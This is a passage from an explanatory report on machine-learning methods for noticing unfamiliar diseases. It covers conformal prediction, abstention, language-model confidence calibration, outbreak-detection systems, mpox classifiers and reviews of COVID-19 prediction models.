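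The Mahalanobis distance is calculated from the network's internal representation of the patient. For each known disease, it measures how far the new patient lies from the average training patient with that disease, relative to the normal spread in that direction. The score is the distance to the nearest disease. The calculation uses every direction, although only a few may reveal a particular new disease, and nobody can choose the right ones before the disease has been seen. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best exposed one set of unfamiliar images, detection of that set improved by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the same choice could make detection of other sets worse.

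Developers can also use outlier exposure, which trains the network to give every class equal probability when shown an example that belongs to none of them. In the same study, this improved detection of most sets of unfamiliar objects but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects. The medical equivalent would be a model that is better at noticing unfamiliar diseases but worse at diagnosing malaria in a new hospital.

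Open-set recognition adds "none of these" to the classifier's possible answers. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the main designs. Some use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare and extreme observations, to judge whether an input is too atypical to belong to any known class. Others add a layer to the network that estimates the probability of an unknown class. Performance depends heavily on how well the classifier separates the known classes, and few of the methods include a measure of their own uncertainty. All of them need the new disease to look different from the known ones, so they would also fail to distinguish Ebola from typhoid in the first days of fever, when the two look alike.

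### Abstention

A classifier can use any of these measures to decide when to abstain, which means leaving a case unclassified and passing it to a person or a further test. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives a typical rule, in which the model predicts if the entropy is below a threshold and otherwise defers to a clinician. Researchers call the share of cases that a model answers its coverage, a term that has a different meaning in conformal prediction.

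With a stricter threshold, a classifier makes fewer errors but leaves more patients without an answer. Suppose it sees 1,000 patients who all have diseases on its list. It is at least 90% confident about 400 of them and gets 5% of those wrong. It is between 70% and 90% confident about another 300 and gets 20% wrong, and it gets 45% of the remaining 300 wrong. The last column of the table adds 250 patients with an unlisted disease and assumes the classifier is just as confident about them.

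| Rule | Listed patients answered | Errors among answers | Errors after the unlisted disease arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 100% | 21.5% | 37.2% |
| Answer at 70% confidence or more | 70% | 11.4% | 29.1% |
| Answer at 90% confidence or more | 40% | 5.0% | 24.0% |

The strictest rule withholds 600 answers, of which 405 would have been right. It still helps after the new disease appears, but the share of wrong answers among those it allows rises from one in twenty to nearly a quarter. Networks often assign somewhat lower confidence to unfamiliar inputs, so the real increase in errors might be smaller.

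*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a method called Learn then Test, which developers can use to obtain a guarantee for such a rule. Developers apply the rule to patients with known diagnoses and calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were above the permitted limit. For example, a rule with an error rate of 10% has less than a 5% chance of getting 29 answers in a row right. If a threshold chosen in advance gives 29 answers without an error, developers can state with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 10%. Testing several thresholds requires more patients, because one of them might pass by luck. The guarantee applies only to future patients from the same population, which does not include patients with a new disease.

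### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set contains the true one, a frequency called coverage. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, developers train the classifier as usual and set aside some patients with confirmed diagnoses for calibration. The procedure then has three steps.

1. For each calibration patient, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true disease from 1. The result is the patient's score. A malaria patient to whom the classifier gave 94% malaria has a score of 0.06, and one to whom it gave 20% has a score of 0.80.
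2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With *n* calibration patients and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the score in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, subtract the probability of each listed disease from 1, and put the disease in the set if the result is no larger than the cutoff.

With 99 calibration patients and a permitted error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every disease with a predicted probability of at least 15%. A patient with predicted probabilities of 94% for malaria, 4% for typhoid and 2% for dengue gets a set containing only malaria. If those probabilities were 50%, 38% and 12%, the set would contain malaria and typhoid.

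The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that swapping new and old cases would not change the statistics. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that if the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 calibration patients, the new patient's score for the true disease is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has a 90% chance of having a rank from 1 to 90, in which case the set includes the true disease. With *n* calibration patients, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

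The guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but the sets are then less useful. If the classifier's probabilities were random noise, the sets would be random selections of diseases, just large enough to include the right one 90% of the time.

The number of confirmed patients used for calibration matters. With 8 calibration patients and a permitted error rate of 10%, the rule requires the 9th smallest score, but there are only 8 scores, so every set has to list every disease. Nine patients are enough for a 10% error rate, but a 1% error rate requires 99. The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration groups that developers might have drawn. With a single group of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration patients, which usually keeps coverage between 88%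 and 92%.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over patients, so the errors may all fall on one disease. Suppose 5% of patients have a haemorrhagic fever to which the classifier gives little probability. The sets could omit it for all of those patients and still reach 90% overall, as long as they included the correct disease for 95% of everyone else. Developers can prevent this by computing a separate cutoff for each disease from the patients who had it. This guarantees 90% for every listed disease, but it requires at least nine confirmed patients per disease. A disease with fewer must go into every set.

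Officials can also accept a diagnosis only when the set contains exactly one disease and abstain otherwise, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) suggests. Even if 90% of all sets contain the correct disease, fewer than 90% of the accepted diagnoses could be correct. Suppose half the patients get a set containing every disease and the other half get a single diagnosis. The first half's sets are never wrong, so all the errors fall on the second half, and up to 20% of the single diagnoses could be wrong.

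### An unlisted disease and the conformal guarantee

Suppose 20% of new patients have a disease outside the label list, so their prediction sets can never contain the true disease. If the other 80% are like the calibration patients, their sets contain the true disease 90% of the time, and overall coverage falls to 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. Lowering the permitted error rate from 10% to 1% would raise coverage only to about 79%, and even sets that included every disease on the list would miss the same 20% of patients.

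The sets may give no sign of the problem. If the new disease resembles severe malaria, the patient gets the same single-label set as a clear case of malaria. With three diseases and a cutoff of 0.85, the set can never be empty, because the probabilities add up to one and at least one disease always gets a third or more. An empty set therefore can't serve as a warning that no listed disease fits.

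Xie and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem, in which new and old cases are still exchangeable, but there are so many possible labels that any sample lacks some of them. They proved that if the next label has a 20% chance of being new, a method designed for 90% coverage achieves between 70% and 80%. To fix this, they use a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen.

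The method decides whether to include the joker, which stands for any unseen label, by building on an old estimate by Good and Turing. They estimated that the chance of the next label being new is roughly the share of past cases whose label occurred only once. If investigators had diagnosed 200 outbreaks and 30 of the causes had occurred just once, the next cause would have about a 15% chance of being new. The method leaves the joker out when there is enough evidence that the label has been seen before, for example because the case looks unlike any of those 30. If the joker counts as correct for every unseen label, the sets again contain a correct answer 90% of the time.

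This remedy still needs new labels to arrive at a steady rate. That might be roughly true of the causes of successive outbreaks, but not of the patients within a single outbreak, because a new disease can go from no patients to hundreds in a few weeks.

### Conformal tests for unusual patients

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the same ranking argument to test whether a patient is unusual, which doesn't require a diagnosis. The method starts with any score for unusualness, such as the Mahalanobis distance. It counts the calibration patients who are at least as unusual as the new patient, adds one, and divides by *n* + 1 to get a p-value, where *n* is the number of calibration patients. If 4 of 99 calibration patients are at least as unusual, the p-value is (4 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1), or 5%.

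Officials who investigate every patient with a p-value of 5% or less will, on average, investigate at most 5% of ordinary patients. This limit on false alarms holds whatever score is used, but the score determines how well the test detects a new disease. If a new disease produces the same scores as familiar ones, the test flags about 5% of its patients, which is no better than picking patients at random. The limit also depends on ordinary patients' data staying the same, so a new hospital form could cause many false alarms.

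Twenty slightly odd patients may be stronger evidence than one very odd patient, so investigators would want to combine weak evidence. Fisher's method, a classical way to combine p-values, raises too many false alarms here because every p-value depends on the same calibration patients. If those patients include few unusual people, all the new patients look more unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that when new patients outnumber calibration patients three to one, a combined test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 20% in large samples. They also show how to correct the test.

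Another standard tool, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, does keep its guarantee, which limits the expected share of ordinary patients among those it flags. But with 99 calibration patients, no p-value can be lower than 1%, so if officials screen 10,000 patients and want at most 10% of the flags to be false, the procedure flags either nobody or at least 1,000 patients. It would need about 20,000 calibration patients to be able to flag as few as five.

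### Corrections for changing data

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to restore coverage when the mix of patients changes but the same findings still point to the same diseases. The method weights each calibration score by the ratio of such patients' share of current cases to their share of the calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults and then used where only 5% of patients are infants. Each infant's score gets a weight of 0.1 and each adult's a weight of 1.9. The cutoff is then roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight lies.

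Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. After they changed the mix of measurements, intervals designed for 90% coverage contained the true value only 82.2% of the time. Using the correct weights raised coverage to 90.8%, but results varied more from trial to trial because the weighted method relies mostly on the heavily weighted cases. By a formula they cite, 50 infants and 50 adults with the weights above provide only about as much information as 55 unweighted patients.

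*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the weights must be known exactly or approximated well. Officials might estimate them from a large number of undiagnosed patients. But even perfect weights cannot correct for a new disease, because it changes how likely each diagnosis is given the same findings, and no calibration patient has it. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a similar method for label shift, in which a disease's weight is its new frequency divided by its old one. A new disease has an old frequency of zero, so its weight is undefined.

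Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted error rate after each case:

next rate = current rate + step × (target rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the true label and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 10% and their step of 0.005, each miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.05 points. Nine successes cancel out one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10%.

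The long-run guarantee may take a long time to become useful in an outbreak. With these settings, Gibbs and Candès guarantee that after *T* patients the observed miss rate is within 181 ÷ *T* of the target. This allows any miss rate for the first 181 patients, and it takes 18,100 patients to guarantee a rate within 1 percentage point of the target. In practice, the miss rate may be much closer to the target than the guarantee requires. A larger step also shortens the wait, but the sets then keep growing and shrinking.

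The method also needs each patient's true diagnosis soon after the prediction, which is rarely available early in an outbreak. In Panzi, the laboratory findings were still preliminary four weeks after the alert. The proof also assumes that the largest possible set always contains the true label. If 20% of patients have an unlisted disease, the permitted error rate keeps falling until every set lists every known disease. The sets then still miss the true disease in 20% of patients and don't narrow the diagnosis for the rest. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) found a milder form of this loss in supply-chain data from the COVID-19 pandemic, where an adaptive method restored coverage but made the sets much less informative.

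### Recent uses in infectious disease

Some recent medical work applies conformal prediction to questions with two possible answers. *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level* describes a model that predicts whether a patient's infection is resistant or susceptible to each antibiotic. The model calibrates its predictions separately for each kind of bacterium, each antibiotic and each answer. Without this separation, good results on susceptible infections could hide frequent errors on resistant ones.

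*Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* uses conformal sets to screen people from recordings of their coughs. A set with both labels, tuberculosis and no tuberculosis, indicates that the person needs another test. The study treats each person as one case, even if they have several recordings. Coughs from one person resemble each other more than coughs from different people do, so counting each recording as a separate case would break exchangeability and make the coverage figure misleading.

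A classifier that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has tuberculosis, can still be correct when the disease is new. A patient with an unknown lung disease does not have tuberculosis, so the set can contain the correct answer, "no tuberculosis". But the calibration patients without tuberculosis had other illnesses. If the new disease causes a cough like that of tuberculosis, the sets could leave out the correct answer much more often than the permitted rate. A confirmatory test would catch many of these errors, and *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, recommends laboratory confirmation or referral to a specialist when a model's output is uncertain. But a set that contains only "tuberculosis" doesn't look uncertain, so clinicians might not order the test.

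### How language models express confidence

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is not restricted to a fixed list of diseases, so its answer can be that none of the usual causes fits. The simplest way to gauge its confidence in an answer is to ask for a number.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) compared six models' stated confidence with their accuracy on 2,000 medical exam questions. The expected calibration error ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12.7 for GPT-4o. Across subjects, it was lowest for skin diseases (4.1) and highest for social and preventive medicine (14.1), where the models were consistently overconfident. That subject includes epidemiology, but the researchers did not check whether its questions were harder.

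Newer models can still be poorly calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all its answers. In one test, its average confidence in that range was 98.5%, but only 83% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found two models whose stated probabilities were more accurate than the human tester's, but newer models were not always better calibrated. Longer reasoning can worsen calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error on logic problems was 34.1 points before it solved them and 47.2 points afterwards.

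Developers can correct much of the error in a model's stated confidence if they have questions with known answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence in four models had calibration errors of 16 to 27 points. After the researchers replaced each stated level with a value fitted to the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions, the errors fell to between 0.5 and 3.2 points. Like temperature scaling, this correction holds only for questions similar to those used to fit it.

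Another method asks a model the same question several times and treats agreement as confidence. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, collected eight answers to each medical exam question from a fairly small model. All eight agreed on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). The researchers then showed the model evidence against its own answer. It changed wrong answers more often than right ones, which gave them some basis for deciding when the model should abstain. With a permitted error rate of 15%, their rule answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. The guarantee on the error rate again requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions. With a new disease, all eight answers would draw on the same training data about old diseases, so agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

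A model can also have an explicit option to abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) added this option to medical exam questions and, in a separate test, deleted details essential to the right answer. They measured uncertainty by the size of conformal sets. Adding the option usually raised uncertainty far more than deleting the details did. Most of these models were therefore more sensitive to the answer choices than to missing evidence, a serious weakness when the decisive laboratory result has not arrived or no test for the disease exists yet.

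## Experiments with unseen diseases and changed data

Researchers can test whether a model notices an unfamiliar disease by leaving that disease out of the training data and giving the model data from patients who have it. They know the right diagnoses, so they can count the errors, which nobody can do early in a real outbreak. Medical researchers have run few such tests. *CheXseen* (2021), a study of chest X-ray models, found no earlier work on how medical image classifiers perform on unseen diseases. A later review, *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, found only three papers on detecting emerging or unknown diseases from the text of patients' records.

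### Withheld diseases in simulated patients

*Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) used simulated patients generated from an expert system, a program that stores how often each of 830 diseases causes each symptom. Each patient had 5 to 8 symptoms. The researchers trained small neural networks on 160 very common diseases and withheld 160 others, one with similar symptoms for each common disease. For example, melanoma was withheld as the match for actinic keratosis, a scaly patch of skin caused by the sun.

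They compared three ways of answering "none of the above". The simplest is to abstain when the classifier's confidence is low. The second adds a category trained on about 100 cases each of another 160 diseases. The third uses those same cases for outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly across the known diseases when given such a case. The table shows how many patients with common diseases each method diagnosed correctly, at three levels of error on the unseen diseases.

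| Unseen-disease patients wrongly given a common diagnosis | Low-confidence rule | Extra category | Even probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 89.5% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| 30% | 93.4% | 95.8% | 94.7% |

The extra category did best at every level, but by less than 5 percentage points. Cutting the error on unseen diseases from 30% to 10% lowered every method's share of correct diagnoses by at least 16 percentage points. Almost all of that loss came from rejecting patients with common diseases. In one run, a related model set to the 10% level rejected 23.5% of those patients and diagnosed only 0.5% of them with the wrong common disease.

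These rates would produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 patients had an unseen disease, the model would flag 90 of them and about 2,330 patients with common diseases, so only about 1 in 27 flagged patients would have an unseen disease.

The models made some errors with high confidence. One simulated patient had tetanus, with jaw pain, muscle spasms and rigidity after an injury. A model that had never trained on the extra diseases diagnosed whiplash with 95% probability, while three models that had trained on them rejected the case. Two of these four models assigned a probability above 99% to viral pneumonia in a newborn with Addison disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. Three of the four also rejected the case of a child with impetigo, a common skin infection that was in their training data.

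The researchers then divided the training data among four imaginary hospitals that could not share records, so that a disease familiar at one hospital could be unseen at another. They used the diagnosis from whichever hospital's model was most confident. With the extra category, and errors on unseen diseases held at 10%, correct diagnoses fell from 79.3% to 74.3% when half the common diseases occurred at more than one hospital, and to 70.6% when no disease did.

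Using look-alike diseases makes the test demanding and realistic, since early Ebola closely resembles typhoid. But the simulated patients have only the symptoms listed in the expert system, at the frequencies stored there. A more serious problem is that the researchers could hold the error at 10% only because they knew how the model had scored the withheld diseases. In a real outbreak, officials would have to set the threshold using patients with known diseases, and would learn only afterwards how many cases of the new disease it had missed.

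### Hidden outbreaks in hospital records

Aronis and colleagues used data from real patients to test DUDE, their system for detecting an unmodeled respiratory disease. To simulate an unknown disease, they mixed patients who had tested positive for one virus with patients who had tested negative for everything. They did this with influenza and two other respiratory viruses over five years, to produce fifteen outbreaks. For each alarm threshold, they counted the false alarms before an outbreak began and the days from its start to the first alarm, then averaged the results.

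They recorded the time to detection as zero days if a false alarm came before the outbreak, so a system that raised an alarm every day would appear to detect every outbreak immediately. The detection times therefore mean little without the number of false alarms.

In these fifteen tests, the version of DUDE that used only the 30% most unusual patients detected outbreaks faster than the ordinary version at almost every level of false alarms. Developers who relied on the tests would have chosen that version, but it missed the real enterovirus outbreak.

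Aronis and colleagues ran a similar test of the group's later system, ILI Tracker, in Pennsylvania. They trained it on records from five emergency departments between 2010 and 2014 and ran it on the following year. It marked 25 August 2014 as unusual, and then four more days in the week from 2 September. Most of the patients whose records fitted the known diseases least had respiratory illness. The researchers attribute the signal to enterovirus D68 because the symptoms and timing match, but they had no test results for the virus from these patients. A standard method, which predicts each day's symptom counts from the previous seven days, detected the change 14 days later than ILI Tracker did.

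This is a good result for a disease that was absent from the model. An alarm on 25 August would have been useful in Pittsburgh, but hospitals in Missouri and Illinois had already told the CDC in mid-August about unusual numbers of severely ill children.

The researchers also copied 2,787 patients from September 2014 into the records for March 2015, when influenza and other viruses were circulating. ILI Tracker gave a signal on the second day, after 152 of these patients had arrived, but gave none for March when run without them. The test's design made quick detection easier. The departments normally saw about 700 patients a day, so the added patients made up roughly a tenth of the total from the start, whereas a new disease may begin with a handful of cases. The copied patients also came from a period the system had already flagged as unusual, and the researchers selected them for symptoms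 typical of that outbreak.

*Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that looks for new combinations of words in chief complaints, the short notes of why patients came to the emergency department. In blinded evaluations, New York City's health department found that the system identified more events of public health interest than a leading existing method, with a lower rate of false positives. This evaluation is closer to real use than a test with a hidden virus, because health officials judged which clusters they would want to know about. However, a cluster can interest officials without being a new disease, and comparing two systems' alarms cannot reveal events that both missed.

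### Mpox pictures from other sources

During the global mpox outbreak of 2022, developers could test whether a classifier trained on pictures of mpox still worked on pictures from elsewhere. The disease was not unseen, because they had pictures of it to train on. Such a classifier could help because the rash can resemble chickenpox or measles, as *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models* explains. A laboratory test for the virus's genetic material remains the standard for diagnosis.

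In *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images*, Vega, Schneider and Satagopam (2023) found that an image collection described by its makers as the first public one consisted of medically irrelevant pictures taken from Google and photography sites. Other researchers had trained several early classifiers on it and claimed extraordinary performance. After running their own experiment, Vega and colleagues concluded that such models do not necessarily get their accuracy from features relevant to the disease. For example, if the mpox and chickenpox pictures come from different websites, a classifier can score well by learning the style of each site, and testing it on more pictures from the same collection would not expose the problem.

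Images from patients are a better test. *Using AI to Differentiate Mpox From Common Skin Lesions* combined images from a Melbourne sexual health clinic with images from the web, and tested its models on held-out and external images. At first the best model recognized 55 of 70 mpox images. When the researchers used only a region of interest in each image, it recognized 66. This suggests that the rest of the image had caused some of the errors.

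*A deep-learning algorithm to classify skin lesions from mpox virus infection* reports a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 90% on its whole test set. Sensitivity was only slightly lower, at 89%, on mpox pictures that the researchers collected from new patients at Stanford University's medical center. The model performed well on lesions less than a week old but missed more lesions on the head. If 1% of the people tested had mpox, only about 1 in 12 of those it flagged would have the disease.

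These studies show that a classifier for a known disease can work on new patients when its training pictures are sound. They don't test how one would handle a rash that no doctor has seen.

### Language models and missing answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could recognize when every specific answer to a question was wrong. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the changed questions and kept the 68 for which this was now the right choice. Six models then answered both versions.

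All six models were less accurate on the altered questions. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, the only two models in the test designed to reason at length before answering. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest drop, from 81% to 43%, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. The tests took place in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

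Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should not be affected, because the medical content of the question is the same. This is a little too strong, since a model can reason and still have learned from exams that "none of the above" is rarely correct, so it may prefer a mediocre specific answer. But in an outbreak, this habit would do the same harm as poor reasoning.

A model should also abstain when it lacks the evidence to answer. Machcha and colleagues deleted details from their exam questions and asked human annotators whether abstaining was medically appropriate. The annotators thought it was in 77.6% of cases. The model abstained in only 13.2% of the cases where it should have. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that it rarely abstains without need.

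The percentages can also be read less favorably. They are consistent with a sample of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention, where the model abstained on 7 and was right to do so on 5, or about 71%. A model that abstained at random would have been right slightly more often, about 78% of the time. These figures give no evidence that the model could tell when to abstain, though seven abstentions are far too few to prove that it could not. Among the Qwen models in the study, turning on the extended reasoning mode made abstention slightly less frequent.

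Agreement between repeated answers is also a weaker sign of correctness on harder questions. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the share of a small model's unanimous answers that were wrong rose from 13.4% on MedQA to 79.0% on a set of expert-level questions. A health agency that had learned to trust unanimous answers by testing the model on ordinary exam questions would have been badly misled on the harder ones. The models also kept most of their wrong answers when given contrary evidence, abandoning 14% to 26.5% of them, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones.

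More recent models still depend heavily on answer choices. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, September 2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without the choices. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to write their own answers. The two models built for medicine had the largest drops. Some of the fall may come from questions that have several defensible answers without the choices.

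Memorization doesn't seem to explain the high multiple-choice scores. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the answer choices alone, which suggests that they had seen those questions before, but they were just as accurate on the rest. The result matters for outbreaks because investigators don't have a short list of causes that is certain to include the right one. It is not a test of abstention, however, and none of these four studies included the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those models may handle a missing answer much better, but high exam scores alone would not show that they do.

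### Classifiers trained on simulated epidemics

In *Early detection of disease outbreaks and non-outbreaks using incidence data*, Gao, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from case counts alone whether an outbreak is coming. They trained their classifiers on simulated epidemics because health agencies tend to stop counting diseases that fizzle out, which leaves few real examples.

The simulations used an SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, with added random noise. In this model, an epidemic can take off when the basic reproduction number, R0, exceeds 1. R0 is the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity and no control measures. In half of the simulations, transmission rose slowly until R0 passed 1, and in the other half R0 stayed below 1. The classifiers received 400 time steps of infection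 counts and had to recognize an approaching outbreak before it took off. In the simulations where R0 passed 1, the counts ended at that point.

This is possible in principle because small clusters last longer as R0 approaches 1. A cluster that starts with one imported case has an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R0) cases, including the first, which is 2 if R0 is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. The counts therefore fluctuate more, and a high count on one day is more likely to be followed by a high count on the next.

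Gao and colleagues summarized each series with either five early-warning indicators of this kind or 22 general statistics. They trained 32 classifiers, one for each combination of these two feature sets, four kinds of simulated noise and four learning algorithms. On simulations not used in training, every classifier scored at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores fell as low as about 0.7 when the classifiers had only a short stretch of data from long before the crossing.

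Results varied much more on real data. Half of the classifiers reached 90% accuracy on 19 series of COVID-19 counts from Singapore, but only 9 of the 32 exceeded 90% on 194 series from 18 countries. All of these series preceded outbreaks, so a classifier that always predicted an outbreak would have scored 100%. Most classifiers that did well on them failed on SARS data from Hong Kong, where the right answer was always "no outbreak".

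Two classifiers were right every time on the Singapore, 18-country and Hong Kong series, and they separated outbreaks from non-outbreaks perfectly in a fourth set from Edmonton, Canada. Both used the five indicators and logistic regression, one of the simplest algorithms in the study. But the researchers used this real data to pick the best of the 32 classifiers, so it cannot show how well those two would do on the next disease. A fair test would need new outbreaks, chosen after the two classifiers were fixed.

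The real series also make the task look easier than it is. The 1,200 Hong Kong samples are random slices of a single series, all from the 58 days between 15 May and 11 July 2003. They overlap heavily and show the tail of an epidemic that was already shrinking, which is different from a new germ that never spreads. The Hong Kong numbers count people who were ill at the time, while the COVID-19 numbers count new infections. The researchers spread Singapore's weekly totals evenly over seven days, which by itself makes neighboring days alike. A classifier could therefore have separated the two diseases by how the counts were made. The Edmonton data avoid this problem because they contain both outcomes, but they include only 14 series.

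The researchers took the COVID-19 series from periods between waves, when each case was infecting fewer than one other person on average. The classifiers were therefore predicting the return of a known epidemic, not the first appearance of a new disease. The simulation also leaves out viruses that already spread well when they first infect people, which would give no warning through a gradual rise in transmission. In the simulation, transmission always starts below the epidemic threshold and rises in a straight line.

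Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes everyone mixes equally and that transmission rises steadily. They also tested whether undercounting mattered by multiplying the COVID-19 counts by five, and found little effect. This test is weak because multiplying every count by the same number leaves indicators such as the correlation between days unchanged. In Panzi, the share of patients who were officially counted rose as teams searched more widely. A simulation could include changing search effort, but its designers would have to guess how it changes.

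### How withheld diseases differ from new ones

Researchers who hide a disease from a model already know how it affects people. Aronis and colleagues hid respiratory viruses from DUDE, a system that used 65 findings clinicians had chosen for influenza-like illness. Enterovirus D68 can cause paralysis, which was not on the list, and DUDE detected the outbreak only because the virus also caused breathing trouble. A disease that caused paralysis without a cough or sore throat would not have entered the data, and tests with hidden influenza could not have revealed that gap, however many were run.

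Researchers also need a reliable diagnosis to score a test. Aronis and colleagues used laboratory results to determine when each hidden outbreak began. They could not check a weaker signal this way, which ILI Tracker gave on 24 November 2014, when nine of the ten most unusual patients had respiratory illness. They say its source remains unknown. It may have been a false alarm or a real outbreak that nobody diagnosed, so it can't be used to judge the system.

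The number of different diseases in a test also limits the conclusion. The fifteen hidden outbreaks came from only three viruses. Even if a detector caught all three, and they were a random sample of the diseases it might be used on, its true detection rate could be as low as 37%, because a detector with that rate has a 5% chance of catching three out of three. Catching 160 out of 160 diseases would raise this lower limit to 98%.

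But neither limit applies to the next new disease, because researchers can't randomly sample diseases that nobody has found. They can test a detector only on diseases that doctors have already learned to tell apart from similar illnesses. A disease that people keep mistaking for malaria is unlikely to be in the test, although a detector would be most useful for finding diseases of that kind.

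## What reviews and hospital records showed about COVID-19 models

COVID-19 has been the largest test of models built during a new outbreak. Developers published hundreds of them within about a year, using whatever records hospitals could supply. Reviewers found very few that a hospital could rely on. Most of the faults they found were ordinary errors in collecting and analyzing data, which would have spoiled a model of any disease.

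### Hundreds of models, few sound ones

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a living review, meaning that the reviewers repeated their search and revised the results as new papers appeared. The first version covered 31 models found by 24 March 2020, and the last update, published in 2022, covered 731 found by 17 February 2021. Of these, 125 were diagnostic models, which the reviewers left out of the last assessment because widely available laboratory tests had reduced hospitals' need for them. The other 606 comprised 381 new models for predicting who would catch COVID-19, become severely ill or die, and 225 tests of existing ones on other patients.

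At least two reviewers independently assessed each paper with PROBAST, a checklist that covers the choice of patients, the predictors, the outcome and the statistical analysis. A high risk of bias means that the reported accuracy is probably too high, but it does not prove that the model fails. The reviewers rated 545 of the 606 (90%) at high risk, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Earlier updates had found none at low risk. Only seven of the 29 were new models. The other 22 were tests of existing models, all from one study of 411 patients at a single British center.

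The statistical analysis was the weakest area, with 87% of the models at high risk, compared with 18% or less for each of the other areas. It was the only area that fell short for 151 models. Their developers had adequate data and could have avoided the problem with better statistics.

The most common fault was too few patients, which affected 67% of the models. The median development sample was 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome the model was meant to predict. When a model is built using many possible predictors and data on only 74 deaths, some predictors will match the deaths by chance, and the model will be less accurate on new patients. In an early update, Wynants and colleagues listed a model of severe illness in children. Its developers built it on 105 patients, only 8 of them severely ill, then tested it on the same children and reported a perfect score. *Predicting COVID-19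 mortality with electronic medical records* describes a study of 27 patients that reported an accuracy of 0.90 (0.5 is chance), with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 0.93. With so few patients, the interval should have been roughly four times as wide.

Some developers made another mistake, specific to working during an epidemic, by leaving out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose 100 people have been admitted, of whom 15 have died, 35 have gone home and 50 are still in hospital. Leaving out those 50 gives a death rate of 30%. If 5 of them later die and the rest recover, the true rate is 20%. A model trained on the reduced data would overstate the risk and learn nothing from the patients with the longest illnesses.

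Eight of the 13 models for the general population predicted a substitute outcome, such as hospital admission for influenza or other pneumonia, because their developers had no COVID-19 data. This was reasonable to try in March 2020, but it assumed that COVID-19 was dangerous to the same people as the older diseases. The assumption was wrong for small children, who are often hospitalized with influenza but rarely became seriously ill with COVID-19.

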